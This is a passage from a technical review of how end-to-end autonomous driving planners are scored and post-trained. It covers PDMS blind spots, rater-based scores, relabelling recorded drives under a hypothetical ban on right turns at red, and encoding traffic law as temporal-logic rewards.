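NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more obvious mistakes to correct. It also picks its plans from a fixed set of human paths, which may have kept it from wobbling, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Its results show that optimising PDMS does not always damage the behaviours PDMS leaves out. Those behaviours can get worse without lowering the score, but whether they do depends on the policy and how it is trained.

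NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, even though the policy's plans had become slightly slower and shorter. The score rose mainly because a plan that fails a gate gets no credit for progress, and the share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the plans that passed, progress hardly changed.

### Differences hidden by a threshold

PDMS counts comfort only as a pass or a fail. Braking at 1 m/s² scores the same as braking at 4 m/s², because the limit is 4.05 m/s². In 291,504 tests of a planner on a scene, the plan failed the comfort check 410 times (0.14%). Nearly every plan therefore gets the two comfort points out of twelve, and training can make the ride rougher without losing them.

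Zhu and colleagues tested the planner Plan-R1 closed loop in nuPlan. After RL, its overall score in replayed traffic rose from 0.855 to 0.889, and its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Both jerk values are far below the limit of 4.13 m/s³, so passengers might not mind. But the comfort term showed no reliable change, so a developer who looked only at that term would not know that the motion had changed.

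Thresholds also leave many plans tied. One version of the DiffusionDrive planner proposes 800 plans for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans tied for the highest PDMS, about 147 on average. Some of the tied plans were almost smooth and others swung back and forth, but PDMS could not be used to choose between them.

### A controller that smooths the plan

The third blind spot is roughness in the plan. Before scoring, a simulated controller follows the planned positions, and a simple model of the car calculates where the car would go. PDMS scores this simulated path instead of the plan, after the controller has removed much of the roughness.

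After RL, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the simulated car's motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the plans of DiffusionDrive's RL version. This removed at least 70% of the jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. In one illustrated scene, a visibly wobbling plan scored 0.979, while the human's path scored 0.878.

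Smoothing a rough plan is part of the controller's job, and passengers feel only the resulting ride. But the roughness matters if the policy comes to rely on one particular controller.

### Gains that reversed in closed loop

To test this, Zhu's team ran five pairs of planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each planner made a new plan every half-second for four seconds, in 288 scenes selected because another planner had failed in them. In one condition, the usual controller and car model followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at the planned positions. Traffic, scoring and starting plans were the same in both. The table gives the average PDMS before and after optimisation.

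| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

For the first three planners, RL helped under one condition and did serious harm under the other. When the controller followed its plans, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before RL and 27 after it, but with playback the number rose from 26 to 111. NoRD improved under both conditions, as did TOAD, which searches for a higher-scoring plan while driving instead of retraining.

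Qwen-Drive's failures built up through replanning. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the RL version's plans had the car slowing down. But the next plan, half a second later, usually set a higher speed for the same moment, by 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road, even though individual plans included slowing down. When the researchers had the car follow its first plan to the end without replanning, the RL version scored almost the same with the controller as with playback.

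The reversal means that these policies' gains depended on how the simulator carried out their plans, and a real car's controller will also differ from the simulated one. It doesn't mean that the policies would crash on a road. Playback lets the car jump to any position in its plan, which no real car can do, so in that respect it is less realistic than the controller. Zhu and colleagues did not establish which feature of the plans caused the reversal, and they tested only short scenes in which other traffic did not react.

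### What it means to outscore a human

In the *DriveZero* results, human drivers had perfect marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and 87.5% for progress. If we assume full marks for comfort, the formula gives

(5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.948

which is exactly their reported score. (Averaged subscores do not usually reproduce the average PDMS, as *PlanWAM* (2026) warns, but they do when everything except progress is perfect.) All the points that people lost on this test were for progress, so a policy can overtake them only by getting further in four seconds.

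A policy can therefore make up for some collisions by driving farther. If it raised progress from 87.5% to 92.5% and kept everything else perfect, it would score 0.969. It could then cause a collision in about 2 of every 100 scenes and still match the human average. DriveZero-Scale also gave up some safety for more progress, but to a lesser degree.

Zhu and colleagues did not test DriveZero, and nothing in their results shows that it drives worse than people. In their own run of the benchmark, the human recordings scored 0.9455 and a camera planner called DrivoR scored 0.948, so DriveZero is not the only planner with a narrow lead over people. Such a lead supports only the claim that the policy did better than people on a particular weighting of five measurements, in selected scenes lasting four seconds. Those measurements don't cover driving direction, red lights or the smoothness of the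 plan, and they provide little evidence about a whole journey. Any broader claim requires measuring those things separately.

### Finer scores and separate measurements

Some evidence suggests that when a score omits a behaviour, adding a term for it helps. When TOAD searched for plans with a high predicted PDMS, direction compliance in its top-scoring candidates fell from 0.94 to 0.91 within one round. A version that searched under the EPDMS terms, which include direction, kept compliance at 0.99 on the original scenes. The two versions also differed in their trained networks and other weights, so the added term may not explain the whole difference.

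Adding terms to the score does not ensure that earlier gains carry over. Zhu and colleagues tested both ReCogDrive versions and Qwen-Drive on NAVSIM's full second test, where each planner has to plan again from rendered images and shifted starting positions. None of the three showed a reliable EPDMS gain from RL. Extended comfort fell sharply for all of them, from 0.76 to 0.33 for ReCogDrive-2B on the original scenes. NoRD's score did rise, from 0.178 to 0.257.

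A continuous comfort score can replace the pass/fail thresholds. In the strictest of the three versions tested, a car loses points in proportion to how much of the limit it uses, so braking at half the permitted rate scores at most 0.5 instead of 1. DiffusionDrive's RL version kept 65% to 75% of its lead over the imitation version under this score, and more under the other two. The lead persisted partly because comfort is still measured after the controller smooths the car's motion. The researchers rescored existing plans and did not train a policy with the new score.

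They also recommend reporting measurements such as jitter and peak jerk alongside the total, and repeating tests with a different way of carrying out the plans. These diagnostics are informative because the policy was not trained to improve them. They become less informative if developers keep choosing the version with the best diagnostics, because that choice optimises them too. Knox and colleagues' objection to tuning a reward by trial and error also applies here. Diagnostics can also detect only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to measure.

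### Using people's ratings as the score

People can also judge plans directly. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that PDMS is a poor fit for rare emergencies. It requires the position and future path of every obstacle, which are hard to specify for a flock of birds, and it gives zero to a car that puts a wheel off the road to avoid a crash. Their Waymo dataset contains 4,021 recordings of unusual situations. For a chosen moment in a recording, expert raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10.

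The *rater feedback score* (RFS) compares a new plan with these paths 3 and 5 seconds ahead. A plan close enough to a rated path receives that path's mark. At 3 seconds, the basic tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways, adjusted for speed, according to *MTR-VP* (2025). Outside the tolerance, the mark falls exponentially, but never below 4.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to close two loopholes in RFS that arise when it is used as a reward. First, a plan can swerve at 4 seconds without losing points if it is back in place at 5 seconds. Second, a plan receives its highest score against any of the three paths, so a policy can overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to imitate in the training scenes.

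Their method, DIAL, changes both rules during training. It checks the plan every second from 1 to 5. It also replaces the best single mark with a weighted sum over all the rated paths:

score at one moment = Σ wₚ yₚ dₚ, where wₚ = exp(τyₚ) / Σ exp(τy)

Here yₚ is the mark that raters gave path p, dₚ falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that path, and τ sets how strongly the sum favours the best-rated paths. If two paths have marks of 9 and 6 and τ is 0.3, their weights are 0.71 and 0.29. A plan that matches only the first path scores 0.71 × 9 = 6.4, and a plan that matches only the second scores 1.7. Under the original rule, these plans would have scored 9 and 6. The weights depend only on the raters' marks, so the policy cannot change them by moving its plan.

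DIAL also generates 16 plans per scene, two for each of eight intentions such as turning left or braking, and makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. The team trained on 338 rated recordings and tested on 100 others, using the standard RFS for both.

| Reward used in training | Best RFS on the 100 test recordings |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.99 |
| Checks every second | 7.97 |
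| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Both, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Both, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |

The weighted sum helped, but the extra checks alone did not. The test could not have shown the main benefit of the extra checks, because the standard RFS scores the path only at 3 and 5 seconds and doesn't measure how sensibly the policy drives in between. A fair test would need a measure that covers the whole path.

The human drivers' own paths averaged 8.13, slightly below DIAL's best result. That lead is weak evidence of better driving, because the test had only 100 recordings and the team also used them to choose which stage of training to report. The scores also can't be compared with those from Waymo's hidden test, where *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published methods.

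One experiment showed a clear sign of overfitting. When all 16 plans followed the single intention that the policy had predicted, RFS kept rising to 8.16 on the training recordings after it had begun to fall on the test recordings. Developers can detect this only if they keep some rated scenes out of training.

### When the score leaves out the law

PDMS does not account for the council's ban on right turns at red, just as it does not account for driving direction. Suppose a car is 6 metres from the stop line, the light is red and the way is clear. One plan stops at the line, and the other turns right and covers 20 metres. PDMS measures progress by dividing the plan's distance by the greater of that distance and PDM-Closed's. If PDM-Closed also covers 20 metres, the waiting plan gets 0.3 for progress and a PDMS of 0.71, while the illegal turn gets a PDMS of 1, so training on PDMS pushes the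 policy towards the turn. If PDM-Closed waits at the line, both plans get a PDMS of 1, and training favours neither.

EPDMS has a traffic-light gate that would reduce the illegal turn's score to zero, but the human filter removes this penalty wherever the recorded driver also turned. Xiaomi's violation rate similarly leaves those scenes out. In the invented logs, drivers turned in 8,000 of 10,000 approaches, so a policy could turn illegally in all of those without lowering its score. In another 1,900, something blocked the way and the collision terms already discouraged turning. That leaves 100 approaches in which the gate would change which plan scores best.

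The company could switch off the filter for traffic lights, but the filter was meant to guard against labelling errors. Someone would first have to check the light colours, which nuPlan's software only inferred from the traffic.

Human ratings would also need updating when traffic law changes. If a rater gave a 9 to a well-judged turn on red when such turns were legal, a policy rewarded with that rating would keep making the turn after a ban until someone rated the scene again.

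## Using old recordings under a new objective

Once the ban on right turns at red takes effect, the company has recordings of thousands of drivers making a turn that is now illegal. The recordings are still useful if the company stops treating the driver's action as the right answer. For each recorded moment, it can list many actions the car could have taken, score them under the new rule and train the policy on the scores. Several research groups already train policies this way, although their goal was to make driving safer, not to keep up with the law.

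### What a rule change leaves intact

After the ban, the driver's turn is no longer an example to follow, but the log is still an accurate record. The camera images still show what the intersection looks like. The map, the colour of the light and the positions of people and vehicles are still correct for that moment, and the car still brakes and steers as it did.

The recorded movements of other road users are only partly valid under the new rule. A pedestrian would probably step off the kerb under either rule, but a car that turned right on red from the cross street should now wait. A policy trained on the old traffic may slow down for cars that no longer pull out, and lose a little time. The opposite change would be more dangerous. If the city lifted the ban after ten years, the logs from those years would contain few cars pulling out on red, so a policy trained on them would have few examples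 from which to learn to anticipate such cars.

The old logs barely cover situations that arise only under the new rule. For example, drivers in a right-turn lane now wait through the whole red phase, and a queue builds up behind them. In the old logs, a car seldom waited long at the line when its way was clear.

### Relabelling a recorded moment

*Relabelling* gives recorded situations new scores or preferred actions under a new reward, without anyone driving them again. It takes five steps:

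1. Take one moment from a log, with its images, map, light colours and road users.
2. Generate candidate trajectories, which are timed paths the car could follow over the next few seconds.
3. Simulate each candidate. A controller steers a model of the car along the path while the recorded traffic replays around it.
4. Score each simulated path with the new reward.
5. Train the policy to make high-scoring candidates more likely when it sees that moment's images.

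Suppose the company adds a gate for the ban to PDMS. The gate is 0 if the car crosses the stop line on red to turn right, and 1 otherwise. For the same car as before, 6 metres from the line and about to turn right, the scores are:

| Recorded moment | Candidate | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, way clear | Turn | 1 | 0 |
| Red light, way clear | Wait at the line | 0.71 | 0.71 |
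| Red light, pedestrian crossing | Turn | 0 | 0 |
| Red light, pedestrian crossing | Wait at the line | 1 | 1 |
| Green light, way clear | Turn | 1 | 1 |
| Green light, way clear | Wait at the line | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Only one score changes, but it reverses the preferred action at a red light when the way is clear. In the invented logs, the recorded action is now wrong in all 8,000 approaches where the driver turned. The label can also change partway through an approach. If a driver waited ten seconds for a gap and then turned, waiting was already the better choice for those ten seconds, and under the ban it remains the better choice when the gap appears.

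If the log wrongly records the light as green, as nuPlan's inferred colours sometimes might, the gate leaves the turn's score at 1.

If the company saved the simulated paths from its earlier training, it can skip the first three steps. The ban does not change where the car would have gone, so the company only needs to calculate the new gate.

### Scoring every candidate

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes ZTRS, a camera-based policy that learns from scores like these. ZTRS learns from real images without being trained to match the human's path in any scene. Its candidate paths still come from human driving. The researchers used K-means to group similar paths from the nuPlan drives into 16,384 clusters, each represented by its average, and these four-second average paths are the candidates in every scene.

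The network looks at the images and gives each candidate a probability, π(a | s). Training adjusts the network to raise

J = Σₛ Σₐ π(a | s) Ψ(s, a)

where s is a recorded scene, a is a candidate and Ψ is the candidate's adjusted score. To calculate Ψ, Li and colleagues start with the EPDMS and subtract 0.2 if the candidate is too inconsistent with the plan the policy favoured just before. They then rescale the results to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

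Suppose the only candidates at the red light are turning, waiting and driving onto the sidewalk. Their old scores of 1, 0.71 and 0 become 1.02, 0.33 and −1.36 after rescaling, so training favours the turn. Under the ban, their scores of 0, 0.71 and 0 become −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, so training favours waiting.

Because the sum covers every candidate, the policy doesn't have to discover good actions by trying them. Li and colleagues compared the full sum with REINFORCE, an RL method that samples candidates and learns from their scores. On NAVSIM's ordinary test, two REINFORCE runs scored 75.0 and 72.6 EPDMS, while two runs with the full sum scored 85.3 and 85.5. The full sum is practical because the scenes and candidates never change, so the researchers calculate each score once and reuse it throughout training. The roughly 103,000 training scenes require about 1.7 billion scores.

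A policy that is already confident would still change slowly. In a network that turns its outputs into probabilities in the usual way, the push on a candidate is

π(a | s) × (Ψ(s, a) − average Ψ under the policy)

The push towards waiting is about 0.002 if the old policy gives waiting a probability of 0.1% and turning 99.9%, compared with 0.47 if all three candidates start out equally likely. Li and colleagues avoided the weak push by training the planner from scratch.

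### The same recordings under three rewards

An experiment with ZTRS's reward shows how much the objective can change what a policy learns from the same logs. Li and colleagues first trained a version with only the safety terms of EPDMS, among which they count traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. They then added progress, and finally comfort.

| Terms in the reward | No collision | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
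|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The policy trained for safety alone drove slowly. Adding progress to the objective fixed most of this with only a small increase in collisions, and it required no new recordings. But the experiment changed the balance between familiar aims, which is easier than adding a prohibition. Compliance with traffic lights was between 99.7% and 99.8% in all three versions, so we can infer little from the results about how well a policy would learn a new rule for red lights.

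ZTRS may already have learned something close to the ban. Li and colleagues left the human filter in EPDMS out of their training reward, so a turn on red scored zero even where the recorded driver had made it, provided the log recorded the light's colour correctly. The tests still used the filter, so the published scores do not show whether the policy learned to wait.

Training on only the best candidate for each scene worked much worse than using all the scores. A policy trained to imitate the highest-scoring candidate scored 76.7, compared with 86.2 for one trained to imitate the human. Many candidates score almost equally well, so the best one can differ sharply between similar moments, and extended comfort fell from 80.5 to 18.5. The company could run into the same problem if it replaced every "turn" in its logs with the same way of waiting.

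On NAVSIM's ordinary test, imitating people still beat ZTRS by about a point. ZTRS did better in less familiar situations. On the harder NAVSIM test, which shifts the starting positions, it scored 45.5, while GTRS-Dense, a similar network trained partly on human demonstrations, scored 41.7. (*DriveZero* lists a higher figure for ZTRS, 48.1.) ZTRS also beat GTRS-Dense in every tier of HUGSIM's closed-loop test, by 66.9 to 57.8 in the easiest and 9.8 to 5.8 in the hardest. It made less progress on the harder NAVSIM test, so some of its safety came from driving more slowly.

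### Turning scores into preferences

Developers can also use the scores to build pairs of plans, one preferred and one rejected. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages, using 8,192 candidates clustered from human drives.

In the first stage, the policy learns to match a target probability for each candidate. The target combines PDMS with similarity to the human's path, and Shang and colleagues' formula simplifies to

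target(a) ∝ PDMS(a) × exp(−0.1 × distance from the human's path)

In the second stage, the researchers draw 1,024 plans from the policy. The preferred plan, w, is the one with the highest target probability. The rejected plan, l, is the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method first used to train language models, then reduces the loss

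L = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π₀ is a fixed reference policy, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If the policy is identical to π₀, the loss is 0.69. Doubling the probability of the preferred plan and halving the probability of the rejected one reduces the loss to 0.63.

Shang and colleagues chose pairs this way to reject plans that look human but are unsafe. The method would also work well after a rule change. Once the ban reduces the score of the recorded driver's turn to zero, the candidate closest to that turn becomes the rejected plan, and a good plan for waiting becomes the preferred one.

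The first stage scored 88.8 PDMS and the second raised it to 90.0. When the researchers instead paired the plans with the highest and lowest target probabilities, the score reached only 89.3, so the choice of pairs accounted for more than half the gain. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the full method succeeded on 30.6% of routes and the best of four older methods on 30.0%, a difference of about one route in 220. The paper does not report a closed-loop result without the pairs.

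Keeping similarity to human driving as a training target improved the score. In the first stage, a policy trained on both the human's path and PDMS scored 88.8, compared with 87.2 for PDMS alone and 82.5 for the human's path alone. The PDMS-only policy made more progress but caused more collisions, scoring 95.3 instead of 97.9 for avoiding them.

After the ban, the similarity term would favour the lawful plans that most resemble the old turn, such as rolling quickly up to the line. It would also favour any illegal turn that the gate missed. The company could drop the term in scenes where the recorded action breaks the new rule and keep it everywhere else.

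### Testing the scores by driving

Relabelled logs cover situations that human drivers got into, but the policy may get into others. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores candidates in situations that the policy reaches while driving in CARLA. It uses two training signals.

The first signal comes from actions the car did not take. In each situation, a simplified simulator runs every candidate for two seconds and compares each score with the group's average. The surrounding vehicles briefly continue as they were and then brake, whatever the policy's car does. The second signal comes from the candidate the car followed in CARLA, and it subtracts points for events that occur there, such as 5 for a collision and 2 for a red-light violation. This corrects some of the simplified simulator's errors, but there are far fewer such events to learn from.

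Chen and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time to a version of the planner SparseDriveV2. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 66.43 | 45.45% |
| Staying close to a slowly updated copy of itself | 66.49 | 46.36% |
| Adding scores for untaken actions | 68.40 | 48.18% |
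| Adding penalties from executed driving | 71.10 | 50.45% |

Both signals helped, and driving in the simulator added more than scoring imagined alternatives. The researchers evaluated each policy only once, but when they tested other planners repeatedly, the driving score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.7. The total gain is much larger than that, but on the planner HiP-AD, CRAFT beat the best competing RL method by only 0.52. Policies trained on Bench2Drive also gained 2.18 points on the long routes of longest6 v2, but did not complete more of them successfully.

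The company would need to check CRAFT's reward for imagined candidates before using it for the ban. Running a red light subtracts 40 points, while making the maximum counted progress for two seconds adds about 133. Ignoring the reward's smaller terms, a candidate that runs the light scores higher than one that stands still if it makes more than 30% of the maximum progress. The separate penalty from executed driving works against this, but the developer would still be treating the violation as something that progress can offset.

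The method also keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of update multiplies each candidate's old probability by exp(U/η), where U is the candidate's estimated advantage and η is the strength of the pull towards the old policy. If the old policy gives turning a probability of 99% and waiting 1%, waiting becomes more likely than turning only when its advantage is more than 4.6η higher. The old policy used as the reference also changes gradually, so repeated updates can overcome the original preference.

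One training run takes 6 to 10 hours on eight graphics processors. The company would first have to build the affected kind of intersection in the simulator, with other drivers who obey the ban.

### Scores that people or networks supply

Formulas are only one source of training signals. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for improving a policy after it has learned by imitation. These methods use teacher policies, comparisons between plans, rewards, or a check that selects among plans while the car is driving. A change in the law would require different work for each kind of signal.

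| Signal | What the company would have to redo after the ban |
|---|---|
| Score from written rules | Add the ban and recalculate the scores |
| Teacher policy | Retrain the teacher under the ban |
| Learned reward model | Correct its training labels, then retrain it |
| People's comparisons of plans | Repeat those in which a plan turns on red |
| Records of human takeovers | Remove those in which the driver took over to turn on red |
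| Learned model of future traffic | Adjust how it predicts that other drivers behave at red lights |

A learned reward model is a network that predicts how good a plan is. It can capture qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a lane change looks natural. Yang and colleagues describe IRL-VLA, whose reward model learns from EPDMS labels, and DriveCritic, which learns from people's choices between pairs of plans. The company could update IRL-VLA's reward model by recalculating its labels, but to update DriveCritic it would need people to compare plans again.

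Adding a few new comparisons would not be enough. Suppose a reward model is trained on 900 old comparisons in which people preferred turning on red and 100 new ones, in similar scenes, in which they preferred waiting. If its inputs don't show which rule applied, its best prediction is that people prefer the turn 90% of the time. A policy trained on that model would keep turning on red. The company would have to remove or reverse the old comparisons, or include the rule in force as an input for each comparison.

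### When the lawful action is not among the candidates

Relabelling can teach only actions that are among the candidates. Waiting should be easy to include, because human drivers stop often. Many other rule changes also need only familiar movements. For example, the path into a newly opened bus lane has the same shape as an ordinary lane change.

Rare manoeuvres are harder to recover by rescoring, because they may be missing from the candidates. Suppose a new law requires drivers to pull halfway onto the verge to let an ambulance through. If only a few recorded drivers ever did this, clustering may average their paths with those of drivers who merely drifted to the right. Yang and colleagues make the same point about policies that generate their own candidates, which tend to stay close to the demonstrations. Rescoring cannot recover a manoeuvre that the policy never proposes. CRAFT keeps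 its candidate generators fixed and trains only the part that chooses between their candidates. HiP-AD provides 48 candidates, and the version of SparseDriveV2 that CRAFT uses provides 512.

DriveDPO also has a difficulty because it builds its preference pairs from plans sampled from the policy. If the old policy gives waiting a total probability of 1 in 10,000 in each scene, then 1,024 independent samples will include a waiting plan in only about 10% of scenes. In the rest, the preferred plan would be one that doesn't wait.

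Before training, a developer can check for missing manoeuvres by finding the highest score under the new objective in each affected scene. If every candidate scores zero, the set contains no acceptable action. Adding more candidates can improve some results and worsen others. Li and colleagues found that a trained ZTRS policy scored lower on the harder test when choosing from 16,384 candidates than from 8,192 (43.4 versus 45.5), but higher on the ordinary test (85.3 versus 82.0).

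### Traffic that replays the old rule

Replayed traffic can also produce wrong labels. Suppose the recorded driver turned right on red and the car behind moved up to the line. In the relabelled scene, the policy's car waits, but the car behind still follows its recorded path. If it is 8 metres back and moving at 5 metres per second, it hits the waiting car after 1.6 seconds. A reward that penalised every collision would mark the lawful action as a crash and might rank it no higher than the illegal turn. PDMS avoids this error because it counts only collisions that the policy's car causes.

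Ignoring such collisions does not show how the driver behind would respond. That driver might brake late or try to squeeze past, and the best way to wait could depend on that response. For example, the car might need to slow down earlier to signal that it will stop. The policy cannot learn this from a short replay. ZTRS's results in HUGSIM suggest that training on replayed scenes can carry over to closed-loop driving, but those tests did not include other drivers who expect the car to follow a different rule.

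### No test with a changed law

None of these three methods has been tested under a change in traffic law. Li and colleagues varied the terms of the reward, Shang and colleagues varied the supervision and the choice of pairs, and Chen and colleagues varied the training method and the driving scenarios. Yang and colleagues' list of open problems includes hand-weighted rewards and the need to feed failures back into training, but not changing laws.

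Researchers could run such a test without waiting for a real ban. They could take nuPlan's American logs, check the light colours, rescore every right turn on red as a violation and train a new policy. They would then count how often the policy turned on red when the way was clear, including in scenes where the recorded driver had turned. Comparing it with a second policy, trained on the same logs with the old scores, would show how much of the change came from rescoring.

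## Turning traffic law into a training signal

So far, the company's ban on right turns at red has been a pass-or-fail gate in the scoring. A developer can program one such ban by hand, but a traffic code contains hundreds of provisions. Many have exceptions or vague terms, and some conflict with one another. Researchers have developed ways to translate such provisions into formulas that software can check against a drive, and a developer can use the result as a reward.

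### From a statute to a formula

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked through the German traffic code for dual carriageways. They treated each rule in three steps:

1. Split the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do).
2. Find the exceptions and add the opposite of each one to the premise.
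3. Break both parts down into statements that software can judge true or false, such as "this car is behind that car".

Every finished rule has the same form:

always (premise ⇒ conclusion)

The arrow means that if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true. The formula is written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Besides "always", it has operators for "next", "until" and "eventually". Traffic rules mostly use "always", while descriptions of dangerous events rely more on "eventually" and "until", according to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024).

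German law prohibits overtaking on the right, with exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and multi-lane roads in towns. With the exceptions moved into the premise, the rule becomes:

always ((not in a diverging lane, not in an acceleration lane, not in dense traffic, and either outside a town or on a motorway) ⇒ do not pass on the right)

If the legislature abolished the exception for dense traffic, a developer would delete one condition and leave the rest alone.

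A formula also counts as satisfied whenever its premise is false. A car that never meets a red light satisfies every rule about red lights, so a policy can have a high overall compliance rate and still break a rule every time that rule applies. Esterle and colleagues therefore also measured violations as a share of the time the premise was true.

### The ban as a formula

With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the company could write the ban as:

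always ((date ≥ start of ban ∧ intersection is in the city ∧ signal for right turns is red ∧ car is turning right) ⇒ ¬ car enters the intersection)

Under this wording, a car that enters on yellow and finishes its turn on red complies, because only the moment of entry counts. A car facing a green right-turn arrow may go. The rule refers to entering the intersection rather than crossing the stop line, so a policy can't avoid it by driving around the end of the line, as some of Sisask and colleagues' cars did. The area condition applies to the intersection rather than the car, because a car at the city boundary might be inside the city while the intersection is outside it. Atlanta's version would also need a condition that a sign prohibits the turn.

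The company must enter the date on which the policy will be driving. If the software takes the date from the company's old logs, the premise is false in every scene and no turn ever loses points. Entering the date separately also lets the company score the same log under either law by changing only the date. For dates before the ban, a different formula applies, under which the car may not enter on red *until* it has stopped and the way is clear.

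### Putting numbers on vague words

Writing the logical structure of a traffic rule is often easier than defining each statement in the formula, because the law does not always specify numbers. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they pass. A court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. They defined dense traffic as at least eight vehicles within 20 metres.

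German law also requires enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. A simple version of that distance is

required gap = vt + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, while u and b are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s², a reaction time of one second gives a gap of 20 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 6 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, the gap grows to 28 metres. *SanDRA* (2025) likewise uses a threshold that depends on the reaction time and both speeds.

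These choices affect who counts as breaking the law. When Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of human drivers, the German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time and the Chinese drivers about 4%. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The researchers found many more distance violations than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including the reaction time. The Chinese drivers were not subject to the German code, so their figures measure agreement with the formulas rather than obedience to the law. Such tests are still useful for finding mistakes, because if nearly every driver appears to violate a rule, the formula is probably wrong.

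The distance rule is also hard to encode because it applies only "generally". A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles this with two versions of the rule, one identifying drives that certainly comply and the other identifying drives that certainly violate it. For example, a drive can be a certain violation only if neither vehicle is part of a convoy and the speed exceeds 10 metres per second. Drives that meet neither version remain undecided. A reward could penalise only the certain violations and leave the undecided cases to its other terms.

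Researchers can also take thresholds from human behaviour. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of this field, gives the example of a monitor whose threshold for interfering with other traffic during a lane change came from hundreds of recorded lane changes. This approach is least helpful just after a law changes, because the only recordings show what drivers considered reasonable under the old law.

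### Measuring how far a drive is from compliance

A true-or-false check gives the same result for a car that passes a cyclist 1 centimetre too close and one that nearly hits the cyclist. *Signal temporal logic* can also measure how far a drive is from the rule's limit. This margin, called *robustness*, is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if the drive breaks it.

For a rule that requires a distance of at least d, the robustness at one moment is the distance minus d. If the rule says "always", its robustness is the lowest value over the whole drive, since a single violation breaks the rule. If it says "eventually", its robustness is the highest value, since meeting the requirement once is enough. Two conditions joined by "and" take the lower of their values, and two joined by "or" take the higher.

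Suppose a car measures its distance from a cyclist three times while passing and gets 1.8, 1.3 and 1.6 metres. The city then raises the minimum passing distance from 1.0 to 1.5 metres.

| Minimum distance | Margin at each moment | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 m | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.2 |

The same drive satisfies the old rule by 0.3 metres and breaks the new one by 0.2. To rescore it, the developer changes one number and reuses the recorded distances. The margin also makes training easier. If every candidate path breaks the new rule, a true-or-false score rates them all the same, but robustness is still higher for passing at 1.4 metres than at 1.3.

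Using robustness directly as a reward has side effects. Passing at 3 metres earns a margin of 1.5, which could encourage the car to swing far into the oncoming lane. A developer can prevent this by giving no credit beyond a small margin. Because the "always" operator keeps only the lowest value, a car that is too close for an instant can score the same as one that is too close throughout.

Another problem is that the rules are measured in different units. If a car passes a cyclist 0.2 metres too close and 3 km/h too fast, the combined score is the lower of −0.2 and −3. Moving away from the cyclist would then earn nothing until the car had slowed to within 0.2 km/h of the limit. To correct this, the developer has to decide how many km/h are as serious as a metre, which is another way of choosing weights.

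Robustness is less useful for the ban on right turns. A light is either red or not, and the only natural margin is the car's distance from the intersection. Without a cap on that margin, the policy would receive more reward for waiting 30 metres back than for waiting at the line.

### Ranking rules that conflict

If a developer requires every formula to hold, some situations have no lawful solution. Esterle and colleagues found a conflict within the German code. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let the merging vehicles in one at a time. The code does not list this "zipper merge" as an exception to the right of way.

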